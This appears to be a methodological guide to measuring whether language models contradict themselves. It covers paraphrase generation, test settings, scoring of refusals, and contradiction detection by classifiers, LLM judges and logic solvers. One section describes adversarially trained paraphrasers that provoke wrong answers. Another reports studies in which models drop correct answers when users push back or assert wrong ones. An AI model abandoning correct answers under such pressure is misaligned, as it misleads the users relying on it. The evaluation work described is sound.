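*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* has a measure of how demanding a check is. It takes the share s of all possible answer combinations that satisfy the check and defines the check's informativeness as

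I = −log₂ s

An inverse pair carries 1 bit, exclusivity about 0.42 bits and a transitivity check only 0.19. The same paper corrects a model's score for chance with the formula (score − s)/(1 − s), where s is the score expected by chance. Its scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to words, but a tester can apply the correction to ordinary pass rates. For example, a 90% pass rate becomes 0.8 for an inverse pair and only 0.2 for a transitivity check. The correction assumes that yes and no are equally likely, which is rarely true of real models, so it is best used to compare types of check rather than to judge a model.

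### A test built from a small hierarchy of concepts

*Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, a study by IBM researchers from May 2024, shows what several of these derivations find when a tester combines them. The researchers extracted a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata, with links such as "a surgeon is a medical specialist". They grouped the questions into 119 clusters, and every question in a cluster was supposed to get the same answer:

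- 15 clusters asked about a true link in four wordings, such as "Is a surgeon a type of medical specialist?" and "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?"
- 15 swapped the names, as in "Is every medical specialist a surgeon?", and expected no. The paper calls these "inverse" clusters, although only the names change places and the relation stays the same.
- 66 asked about unrelated specialists, such as whether a surgeon is a hypnotherapist, and also expected no.
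- 12 tested transitivity along paths through the hierarchy.
- 11 tested inheritance, for example whether a type of surgeon has surgery as its field of occupation.

The researchers put the questions to nine open models, all released in 2022 or 2023, and counted a cluster as inconsistent if its answers were mixed. They then asked again with prompts that included facts the models had missed. The table gives the range across the nine models.

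| Clusters | Inconsistent at first | Inconsistent with added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single links (96) | 4.2–40.6% | 6.3–13.5% |
| Paths (12) | 16.7–33.3% | 0–25% |
| Inheritance (11) | 36.4–54.5% | 0–27.3% |
| All (119) | 9.2–41.2% | 5.0–14.3% |

The study's most striking result is that every model failed more than 36% of the inheritance clusters, but there were only 11 such clusters. Seven of the nine models failed four of them, and the other two failed five and six.

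Some of those failures may not be contradictions. The three questions in one cluster are whether a surgeon's field is surgery, whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, and whether the orthopedic pediatric surgeon's field is surgery. Inheritance rules out only one of the eight combinations of answers, yes-yes-no. The scoring counts all six mixed combinations as failures, so a model that answered by coin toss would fail 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% if only yes-yes-no counted. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might answer no to the last question because the precise field is orthopedic pediatric surgery.

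Adding the missing facts helped every model overall, but one model's failures on single links rose from 4.2% to 6.3%. In a smaller test on home loans, some models became slightly less consistent, although the researchers doubt that this difference is statistically significant. The remaining failures are more surprising because the prompt now contained statements such as "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon", so the second round partly tested whether a model could use an answer it had just received.

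The number of questions in a cluster also affects its failure rate. If a model gets each question wrong 5% of the time, independently, it will give mixed answers to 9.5% of pairs but 18.5% of clusters of four. The failure rate also depends on how the errors are spread across clusters. In a separate test, the same models applied ten workplace policies to various specialists, with 14 questions per policy. Two of them, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, each got 13.6% of the questions wrong, but Mistral was inconsistent on six policies and Mixtral on four.

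### Templates or model-written questions

A template is a sentence with gaps for the names, such as "Is [X] in [Y]?" Once written, it takes almost no effort to use, and a person can check its meaning once for the whole test. KonTest generated thousands of checks from two templates. However, any flaw in a template recurs in every question made from it. The IBM researchers' templates produced the ungrammatical but harmless question "is a orthopedic pediatric surgeon a medical specialist?" If a test has only one or two templates, an awkward phrase can cause errors that look like gaps in a model's knowledge of the relation itself.

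A language model can write additional templates with little effort. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) started with three templates per relation and used ChatGPT to add two more. The prompt included the existing templates, such as "[X] was authored by [Y]" and "The author of [X] is [Y]", and gave "[Y] wrote [X]" as an example of a new one. A person can still review every template. Even the existing template "The author of [X] is [Y]" has a flaw, because it suggests a sole author, so a model might reject it for a book with two.

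A model can also rewrite each question separately. This gives more varied and often more natural wording, but every paraphrase needs its own check. For 1,000 questions with five paraphrases each, a tester has to generate and validate 5,000 sentences, whereas five templates would need only five reviews.

How often a paraphrase keeps the original meaning depends on the model that writes it. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven paraphrasing models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of paraphrases that kept their meaning ranged from 64.7% for Qwen2.5-3B to 98.7% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored highest mostly because it changed very little; only 5.1% of its paraphrases counted as highly diverse. DeepSeek-V3 balanced meaning and diversity better, with 96.4% of its paraphrases keeping their meaning and 55.2% counting as highly diverse.

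To reduce drift, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, write a problem as a logical formula, transform the formula by a rule that preserves its meaning, and have a language model translate the result back into English. Changing the English directly can alter the meaning, as in their example of replacing "car" with "vehicle". "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" doesn't, so a model should change its answer.

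Zhou and colleagues report that five of the 360 violations they audited, or about 1.4%, were false alarms, while Cho and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of about 40% with rules that mostly edit the text directly. This gap probably overstates the advantage of working from formulas. GPT-5.4 screened the 360 cases first and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so any false alarm that GPT-5.4 missed went uncounted. The tasks also differed, since Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning from stated premises rather than recall of facts.

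The generated questions can also sound unnatural. One of the study's rules adds a false alternative to a conclusion, which gives sentences such as "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." The six models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave inconsistent answers in 34% of cases when the conclusion changed in such ways and in 16% when only the arrangement of the premises changed. The logic is sound in both cases, but nobody would normally ask the first kind of question, so the 34% rate is weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use.

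### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning

Yu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to reject any paraphrase that adds a condition or changes an entity, number, time or relationship. To check its judgments, they showed people 500 pairs of questions without any model's answers. Hiding the answers was sensible, because seeing a wrong answer may bias someone's judgment of the wording.

People judged that the first paraphrase kept the question's meaning for 83 of 100 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the same for 87.5% of the full set. The rates are close, but people and the model may have accepted different paraphrases. A tester who uses a model as judge should compare its verdicts with people's pair by pair and report how often the model accepted a paraphrase that people rejected.

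The results can also reveal a bad rule. Terragni reports an average failure rate of 18% across 36 rules, and rates of up to 80% for individual rules. When one rule has a much higher failure rate than the others, the tester should read a sample of its questions before concluding anything about the model.

### Searching for wordings that fail

Yu and colleagues trained a model, Hallucination-R1, to paraphrase questions in ways that cause errors. The training has two stages. The first rewards paraphrases that keep the meaning and differ from one another. The second rewards a paraphrase only if it also makes another model, Qwen2.5-3B, give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly.

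They then tested eight models. The figures below are for SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and use the larger of their two paraphrasing models.

| Model answering | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |

The search is useful for both finding and repairing errors. Training Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases raised the share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly in every wording from 6.1% to 16.9%. But the rates in the table don't estimate how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use.

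Taking the worst of five attempts raises the failure rate even without any special training. If GPT-5 had an independent 9.9% chance of failing on each paraphrase, it would fail at least once in five for 1 − 0.901⁵ = 40.6% of questions. The actual figure is 26.0%, more than twice the single-paraphrase rate for the same model and facts. Because it is lower than 40.6%, it suggests that the failures cluster on certain questions.

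The wording is also deliberately difficult, as the prompt for the paraphrasing models suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. This instruction may matter more than the training. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, one paraphrase from DeepSeek-V3, which lacked this training, caused errors in 50.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the trained Hallucination-R1.

Starting only with questions that a model first answered correctly introduces another bias. Any change in correctness must then be from right to wrong, so the original wording looks better than the paraphrase even if the two are equally hard on average. The table also compares models on different sets of questions, because GPT-5 answered 54.9% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly at first and Qwen2.5-3B only 21.3%.

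The scoring, however, lowers the failure rate, because a paraphrase that changes the meaning can't count as a failure but its question stays in the total. An inconsistency rate should exclude such cases from both the failures and the total.

Hallucination-R1 was trained using the errors of Qwen2.5-3B, which may partly explain why that model has the highest worst-of-five rate in the table. Its size may also contribute, since it is the smallest of the four. To compare models fairly, a tester should choose and validate the paraphrases before seeing any answers, then give every model the same ones. The tester should count failures from a targeted search separately.

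## Putting the questions to several models on equal terms

The way a tester asks a fixed set of questions can change a model's contradiction rate, and it can affect some models more than others. In the KonTest results, GPT-3.5 did about as well as Falcon when each question had its own conversation, but far worse when the questions shared one.

The right settings depend on the tester's purpose, which may be to compare what the models learned in training or to predict what users will see.

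| Choice | To compare stored knowledge | To predict ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a new one for each question | several questions in one |
| Question order | no effect in separate conversations | random, and varied between runs |
| Answer format | yes, no or "I don't know" | free text |
| Answer options | none, or several shuffled orders | as in the product |
| Temperature | the same where possible, with repeats | the provider's default, with repeats |
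| Reasoning effort | low and high, reported separately | the provider's default |
| Search | off | on, if users have it |
| Language | one that every model handles well | the users' own |
| Model version | a dated or downloaded version | the current version |

### Shared conversations and follow-up pressure

When questions share a conversation, a later answer may depend on what the user has said as well as on what the model learned. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all released by early 2025, multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers over eight rounds. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to claims of expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85%, against 78% for GPT-4o, but over the follow-up rounds GPT-4o averaged 71% and Claude 63%. GPT-4o's average fell to 64% when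 its instructions described a friendly user.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of pressure in a follow-up from the effect of any answer it contained. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still got 81 trivia questions wrong on a second attempt. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of these answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the phrasing. Supplying a plausible wrong answer led the model to change many correct answers to wrong ones.

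This could affect a consistency test even if nobody argues with the model. For example, the question "Is Colmar in Germany?" contains a possible answer to a later question, "Which country is Colmar in?" Mentioning an answer may have less effect than asserting it, as the users in Tran's experiment did, but asking each question in a separate conversation avoids the problem.

### Answer format and option order

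Forced yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but they leave a model no room to ask whether "Ireland" means the island or the country. Free-text answers allow this, but scoring them can introduce differences that aren't in the answers themselves. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that scoring methods cause much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. When a language model judged the answers instead, the accuracy of two older models had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points across paraphrased prompts.

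A model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Accuracy typically changed by 0–5%, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the grade for the majority of wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that fewer questions kept a single answer as paraphrases were added, which is another reason to give every model the same set of paraphrases.

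Multiple-choice questions add another variable, the order of the options. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) studied how this order affects knowledge probes, methods for deciding whether a model knows an answer. They applied six probes to six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,000 test questions each from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations. One probe used the probability of the model's answer, another used the model's stated confidence, and a third trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. The other three asked the model to check its answer, asked whether it needed more information, or added "none of the above" to the options.

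Shuffling the options cut agreement between a probe's verdicts to around 40%. This measure is stricter than the share of questions that received the same verdict both times, which was 75% for the answer-probability probe on Mistral 7B. For that probe, it combines a 72% overlap between the questions classed as known before and after shuffling with a 28% overlap between those classed as unknown.

Different probes agreed on as few as 7% of questions. This lowest figure was for the stated-confidence and "none of the above" probes, used with Mistral on HellaSwag. The same two probes agreed on 54% of MMLU questions. A bad cut-off may explain the low agreement on HellaSwag, since Zhao and colleagues found that some cut-offs made a probe classify nearly every question as unknown.

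Neither figure measures how often the model changed its answer. To measure that, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a probe classed as known both before and after the question was changed. Mistral gave the same answer to 53–73% of them after the options were shuffled, depending on the probe, compared with 85–97% after a few typos were added. If a test needs options, every model should see the same set of shuffled orders. It would also be unwise to use a single probe to remove questions that a model supposedly can't answer.

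### Temperature, reasoning and search

Setting every model's temperature to zero doesn't necessarily put them on equal terms. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a tester sets the temperature of a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but doesn't apply it. A tester could therefore unknowingly compare one model at zero with another at its default.

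Even models that obey the temperature setting can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and a different batch size can change that order. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero. When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

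Temperature zero also hides how close a decision was. Suppose a model has a 55% probability of answering yes to one wording and 45% to another. At temperature zero the two answers always contradict each other, although the probabilities are only ten points apart. If the probabilities are 95% and 55%, the answers always agree despite a 40-point gap.

Reasoning effort can make a large difference, as GPT-5.4-mini's results on logical rewording showed. Providers define "high" differently, so the length or cost of the replies is worth reporting alongside the effort setting.

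When a model can search, its answer depends on what it retrieves. In Tran's experiments, one retrieved sentence corrected 67–76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer and at most 12% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also spoiled up to 70% of correct answers, depending on the model. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) examined 1,180 conversations with search-enabled models and found that models relying on fewer distinct sources deferred more to the user's phrasing. Temperature had no significant effect. Testers who leave search on should save the retrieved pages so they can tell whether answers differ because the sources changed or because the models contradict each other.

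Asking a question in another language also changes the test. The translation needs checking like any other rewording, and a model with weak French may fail a French question about a fact it can state in English. Comparisons between languages should therefore be reported separately.

### The hidden date

Some systems insert the current date into the instructions that a model receives before the user's question. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied only this date, across all of 2024, for nine open models. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date, but accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by 2.5 points on average and by up to 6 points. Two ordinary days would differ less than these extremes, but the ranking of the top five models on MMLU still changed between 26 and 27 June.

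Testing every model on the same day doesn't cancel this effect. The date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what you'd expect by chance. With downloaded models, the tester can remove the date or keep it constant. With hosted models, the best option is probably to spread each model's questions over the same several days. GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied by up to 4% over one week, though two runs on the same day always gave identical scores.

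### Separating contradictions from random variation

To find out how much a change of wording matters, the tester needs to know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. This means asking the question several times in each wording, always in a new conversation, and recording the share of yes answers for each wording.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a yes to two equivalent questions. If the answers are independent, the chance that one answer to each question will disagree is

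D = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

The chance that two answers to the same question will disagree, averaged over the two questions, is

R = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

Subtracting the second from the first gives D − R = (p₁ − p₂)², which is zero when the wording makes no difference and increases with the gap between the two probabilities.

Suppose three models answer "Is Kinawley in Ulster?" and "Does Ulster contain Kinawley?" ten times each. For each model, comparing every answer to one question with every answer to the other gives 100 pairs, while comparing the ten answers to a single question with each other gives 45.

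| Model | Yes to "in" | Yes to "contain" | Disagreement across wordings | Disagreement across repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50% | 27.8% | 22.2 points |
| B | 5 | 5 | 50% | 55.6% | −5.6 points |
| C | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

If the tester had asked each question only once, models A and B would each have had a 50% chance of a contradiction. The repeats show that wording probably affects A's answers, while B's answers seem random. B's difference is slightly negative because ten answers give only a rough estimate.

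A's result could also be luck. If the wording made no difference, 15 yes answers out of 20 would split as unevenly as ten and five about 3% of the time. A few such splits would be unsurprising among 1,000 pairs of questions, so the average difference over all the pairs is better evidence than the difference in any one pair.

Chance affects some models more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small computational differences had a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that stronger models gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly all rephrasings of a question, while weaker models split more evenly between yes and no. Asking each question only once is therefore likely to add more random contradictions to a weaker model's total.

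In KonTest, Rajan and colleagues partially checked for random variation by comparing answers to a question asked alone with answers to the same question asked at the start of a shared conversation. Only GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers, in less than 1% of cases. Random variation therefore explains very few of the contradictions they found.

### Refusals, "I don't know" and malformed answers

An "I don't know" reply doesn't contradict a yes or a no, but it doesn't show consistency either. Excluding these replies favours a model that answers only easy questions, counting them as consistent favours one that refuses often, and counting them as failures favours one that always guesses.

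The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. KonTest's yes-or-no filter removed 40 of Falcon's 294 checks between separate conversations about places and none of Gemini's. The table shows both models' contradiction rates on these checks, recalculated under each rule.

| Model | Excluded | Counted as consistent | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 19.7% | 17.0% | 30.6% |
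| GPT-3.5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 32.0% | 41.5% |

Falcon can rank first, second or third of the four with the same answers, depending on how these replies are counted. The safest approach is to exclude them from the main rate, report how many there were, and give the other two rates as a check. Refusals, expressions of uncertainty and malformed answers need separate counts, because a model that writes "Kinawley is in Ulster" instead of "yes" has answered the question in the wrong format.

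Some studies grade not answering separately from answering wrongly, so a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues do this for factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade for the original wording differed from its majority grade 21.8% of the time. It was correct on 9.1% of questions with the original wording and 6.8% by majority grade, so changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 15.9 points. At least 5.9 points must therefore come from changes between a wrong answer and no answer.

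Letting a model answer "I don't know" can also make it abstain on questions it would otherwise get right. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B this option, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had consistently got right.

### Hosted models that change

A provider can replace or update a hosted model between two tests. Rajan and colleagues ran KonTest four more times about eight months after the original test. The two downloaded models, Falcon and Llama 2, gave identical results. The hosted models had error rates up to 6% lower, although Gemini's changed by less than 1%. The four later runs, a few days apart, gave similar results, which suggests an update rather than random variation.

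Rajan and colleagues limited this risk by testing each model within about a day and checking for news of updates before and after. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made all its calls to five hosted models within three minutes and recorded the model name in every reply. One provider returned only "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI also supplies a system fingerprint to help users track changes.

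### What to report

For another team to repeat a test, the report needs to state:

- the provider, the model name requested and returned, any version or fingerprint, and the date and time of the calls;
- every question and instruction in full, including the language, the order of any options and any inserted date;
- whether questions shared a conversation, and in what order;
- the temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and search access, with unknown defaults marked as unknown;
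- the number of wordings and repeats, with every raw answer;
- the number of refusals, "I don't know" replies and malformed answers for each model, and how the scoring treated them.

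## Deciding whether answers contradict each other

Ordinary code can detect contradictions between yes-or-no answers, as in KonTest, but open-ended answers need a judge that can tell whether "the US" and "America" name the same country. Any such judge makes mistakes, which distort the inconsistency rate, so it is usually best to choose the simplest method that the answers allow.

### Comparing yes-or-no answers

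The code classifies each reply as yes, no or neither and then applies the consistency checks. This takes almost no compute, and any errors come from misclassifying replies. For example, a rule that checks only the first word would classify "No doubt about it, Colmar is in France" as a no. Asking for one-word answers prevents most of these errors.

The table applies the six Colmar checks to four invented models. Q1 to Q6 ask, in both directions, whether Colmar is in France, whether Colmar is in Haut-Rhin, and whether Haut-Rhin is in France. Q7 asks whether Colmar is in Germany.

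| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Checks broken | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 | 1 |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 1, 5 | 1 |
| C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4, 5 | 3 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | none | 5 |

Model A's answers fail only the exclusivity check, because they place Colmar in both France and Germany. Model B also has one wrong answer, but that answer causes two checks to fail. Its "no" to Q2 contradicts its "yes" to Q1 and its claims that France contains Haut-Rhin and Haut-Rhin contains Colmar.

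Model C answers that Colmar is in Haut-Rhin and that Haut-Rhin is in France, but that Colmar is not in France. It does so in both directions, so it fails both transitivity checks. Model D answers that neither Colmar nor Haut-Rhin is in France, so it fails no checks, although five of its seven answers are wrong.

### Matching names and numbers

An open question such as "Which country is Colmar in?" produces a name, while others produce dates or quantities. Before comparing the answers, the tester normalises them by removing differences in capitals and punctuation, replacing alternative names with a standard one, and converting units and dates to a common format. The alternative names can come from Wikidata, the graph that supplied the questions, which lists them for many of its entries.

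Comparing numerical answers requires a tolerance. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a metamorphic testing tool that treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1. A fixed tolerance like this suits only some quantities, since 0.1 is loose for a probability but far too strict for a city's population.

To compare two free-text answers, LLMORPH uses a small language model to turn each into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. By default, the answers count as equivalent if they score at least 0.8 and as different if they score below 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 is neither, so it breaks a rule that requires equivalent answers and also one that requires different answers.

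Cho and colleagues examined preliminary results and chose these cut-offs to keep 75% of the true faults. Terragni points out that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. The score also works poorly for short factual answers, because "Colmar is in France" and "Colmar is in Germany" contradict each other but have nearly the same wording and topic.

### Natural language inference

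A natural language inference classifier takes two statements and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The tester first turns each question and its answer into a statement, so that answering "no" to "Is Colmar in Germany?" becomes "Colmar is not in Germany". These classifiers can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Running each pair through the classifier in both orders helps catch errors. Contradiction, unlike entailment, always holds in both directions, so a classifier that finds a contradiction in only one order has made a mistake.

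The classifier's main weakness is that whether two answers contradict each other often depends on the relation as well as the wording. "Colmar is in France" contradicts "Colmar is in Germany", but "Alex is a citizen of France" doesn't contradict "Alex is a citizen of Germany", even though the two pairs have the same form. The classifier has to learn this difference in training, whereas a tester who has recorded which relations allow only one value can write that rule into the check.

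### A language model as the judge

A general-purpose language model can follow written instructions about what counts as the same answer. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They instructed it to ignore differences in units, aliases and abbreviations, allow a tolerance for numbers, require exact dates and penalise explicit contradictions. They also gave it four worked examples for each dataset and ran it at temperature zero.

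Madhwal and colleagues asked nine models 1,433 questions that each required several facts, first directly and then broken into steps. A judge compared the claims in the two answers without checking whether they were correct. When GPT-5.1 received all the steps at once, its final answer agreed with its direct answer on 93.6% of questions in one dataset and 64.9% in another. In 67% of the disagreements they analysed for the strongest models, both answers were wrong.

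Some judges rate two claims as inconsistent because one of them is false. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, repeating each pair 100 times. One pair consisted of the claims that the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the Earth is flat. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave this pair a zero, explaining that science supports the first claim and refutes the second. But the shape of the Earth has no bearing on evolution, so the claims don't contradict each other. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake in the replies the researchers checked.

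A judge can also miss contradictions in its own answers. In *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, Song, Son and Lee (2025) asked GPT-4o related questions about causes and effects, each in a separate query. A rule-based check found that 48.9% of the resulting sets of answers were inconsistent. When GPT-4o judged the same sets, it recognised only 39.2% of the inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the consistent ones. A tester who relied on these judgements would have reported an inconsistency rate of about 30%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 51.1% for a judge that calls every set consistent.

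Using a language model as the judge adds at least one call per comparison, so judging can cost as much as the test itself. A sensible compromise is to normalise the answers first and send the judge only the pairs that still don't match.

### Extracting facts from long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, and two answers may conflict on only one of them. The usual approach is to break each answer into triples and compare those. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, do this with a language model in four steps:

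1. List the people, places and other things named in the first answer.
2. List the relations between them.
3. Go through the answer sentence by sentence, writing each fact as a triple, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).
4. Extract triples from the other answers using the same lists of names and relations.

The shared lists make it less likely that the same relation is written as "member of" for one answer and "plays in" for another. But Sawczyn and colleagues found that the model still sometimes used names and relations outside the lists, even when told not to, so they added these names and relations to the lists before the fourth step.

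One version of FactSelfCheck looks for exact matches. If S is the set of other answers, the score for a fact f is

H(f) = 1 − (number of answers in S that contain f) / |S|

A fact that appears in 15 of 20 other answers scores 0.25, and a higher score means the fact is more suspect. Another version asks a language model whether each answer supports the fact. This allows for different wording but takes far more calls. Checking 25 facts against 20 other answers requires 500 judgements.

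Neither score measures contradiction directly, because an answer that omits Robert Smith's band counts against the fact just as much as one that puts him in a different band. To find contradictions, the tester has to apply the consistency checks to the extracted triples. For example, two different towns of birth for the same person conflict, but a missing town of birth doesn't.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

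Comparing answers two at a time would miss the contradiction in Model C's answers, because any two of them can be true together. For example, Colmar could be in Haut-Rhin but not in France if Haut-Rhin weren't in France either. But Model C's other answer is that Haut-Rhin is in France, so the three answers can't all be true.

Huntsman and colleagues give a more colourful example:

- The Earth is flat.
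- The Earth has a blue sky.
- Flat planets have red skies.

Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three together would mean that the Earth's sky is both blue and red. In the researchers' experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave a middling rating to the first and third claims because together they imply a red sky. They treat this as a way to detect the hidden conflict. But those two claims are consistent, so a low rating is strictly a false alarm. GPT-4 would have had the same reason to lower its rating if the second claim had been that the Earth's sky is red, and then the three claims would not have conflicted.

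A second problem with pairwise checking is that false alarms accumulate. A set of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven answers have 21 and 20 answers have 190. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each consistent pair, independently of the others, it will flag at least one pair in 35% of consistent sets of seven and in 98% of consistent sets of 20. Testing only the pairs that a rule connects reduces this problem.

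Song and colleagues measured the difference on two datasets. One has questions and answers about objects in pictures, such as the colour of a desk, but the judge sees only the text. The other has sets of logically linked sentences, and some of these sets are contradictory only when taken as a whole. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models that reasoned step by step. The score averages how well a judge recognises consistent and inconsistent sets. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that calls every set inconsistent scores about 0.42.

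| Judge | Questions, by pairs | Questions, whole set | Sentences, by pairs | Sentences, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Every inconsistent set in the question dataset contains two answers that conflict directly, so a perfect pairwise judge would score 1 on it. GPT-4o's low score must therefore come from mistakes on individual pairs, not from contradictions that appear only among three or more answers. Song and colleagues note that the pairwise method tended to call too many sets inconsistent, as you'd expect if false alarms add up across pairs.

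Showing the judge all the answers at once can also fail, apparently because a single contradiction is easy to miss among a dozen or so unrelated answers. When the researchers merged one inconsistent set of questions with three consistent ones, GPT-4o judged only 29% of the combinations correctly.

Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to score whole sets. After training on similar questions, it reached 0.99 on the question dataset but only 0.43 on the sentences. After training on both datasets, it reached 0.97 on the questions and 0.94 on the sentences. A small trained model can therefore outperform a large general one, but only on material like its training data.

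### Checking the whole set with a solver

A logic solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The tester represents each basic claim by a letter. With F for "the Earth is flat", B for "the Earth has a blue sky" and R for "the Earth has a red sky", the example becomes

F ∧ B ∧ (F → R) ∧ ¬(B ∧ R)

The solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes the whole formula true. No combination does here, so the claims are inconsistent. The last part of the formula rules out the sky being both blue and red. People take this for granted, but without that part the solver would find the three claims consistent.

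Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that conflict on their own. For Model C, one core consists of its answers "no" to Q1 and "yes" to Q3 and Q5. The tester then knows which answers to investigate.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses solvers to test models on 390 cases, each with some premises and several related questions. Of these cases, 120 are about relations, 100 are about time, 80 are about policies and rules, and 90 have incomplete information. In a scheduling case, for example, a model might answer that two meetings can overlap and that the room never exceeds its capacity, even though overlapping meetings would exceed it.

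The model answers whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown. The solver then checks the answers together with the premises. Even a single answer can be inconsistent with the premises, which is not possible in the Colmar test because it supplies none.

Salla and colleagues use four measures for a set of answers:

- set consistency, the share of sets in which all the answers can be true together;
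- prefix consistency, the share of steps at which the answers so far are consistent;
- revision cost, the smallest number of answers that must change to make the set consistent;
- contradiction density, the share of steps at which a consistent set becomes inconsistent.

Only Model D's answers are consistent as a whole, so set consistency for the four Colmar models is 25%. The other measures show how the models differ.

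| Model | Prefix consistency | Revision cost | Contradiction density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/7 | 1 | 1/7 |
| B | 1/7 | 1 | 1/7 |
| C | 4/7 | 2 | 1/7 |
| D | 7/7 | 0 | 0 |

Prefix consistency depends heavily on the order of the questions. Model B scores 1/7 because it contradicts itself at Q2, but the same answers would score 6/7 if Q2 came last. The metric is therefore suitable only for comparing models that received the questions in the same order.

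Salla and colleagues also used the solver to repair answers. After each question, the language model translates its answer into logic, and the solver checks it against the premises and earlier answers. If they conflict, the model receives the answers in the unsatisfiable core and proposes a revision that changes as few earlier answers as possible. After two failed attempts, the current answer becomes "unknown".

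Using the solver raised DeepSeek-R1's set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. Across five models, average set consistency rose from 0.52 to 0.91. DeepSeek-R1 took 1.55 times as long with the solver as without it. Sampling 20 answers to each question and taking a majority vote took 2.75 times as long and reached a set consistency of only 0.63, because each vote used only the answers to one question.

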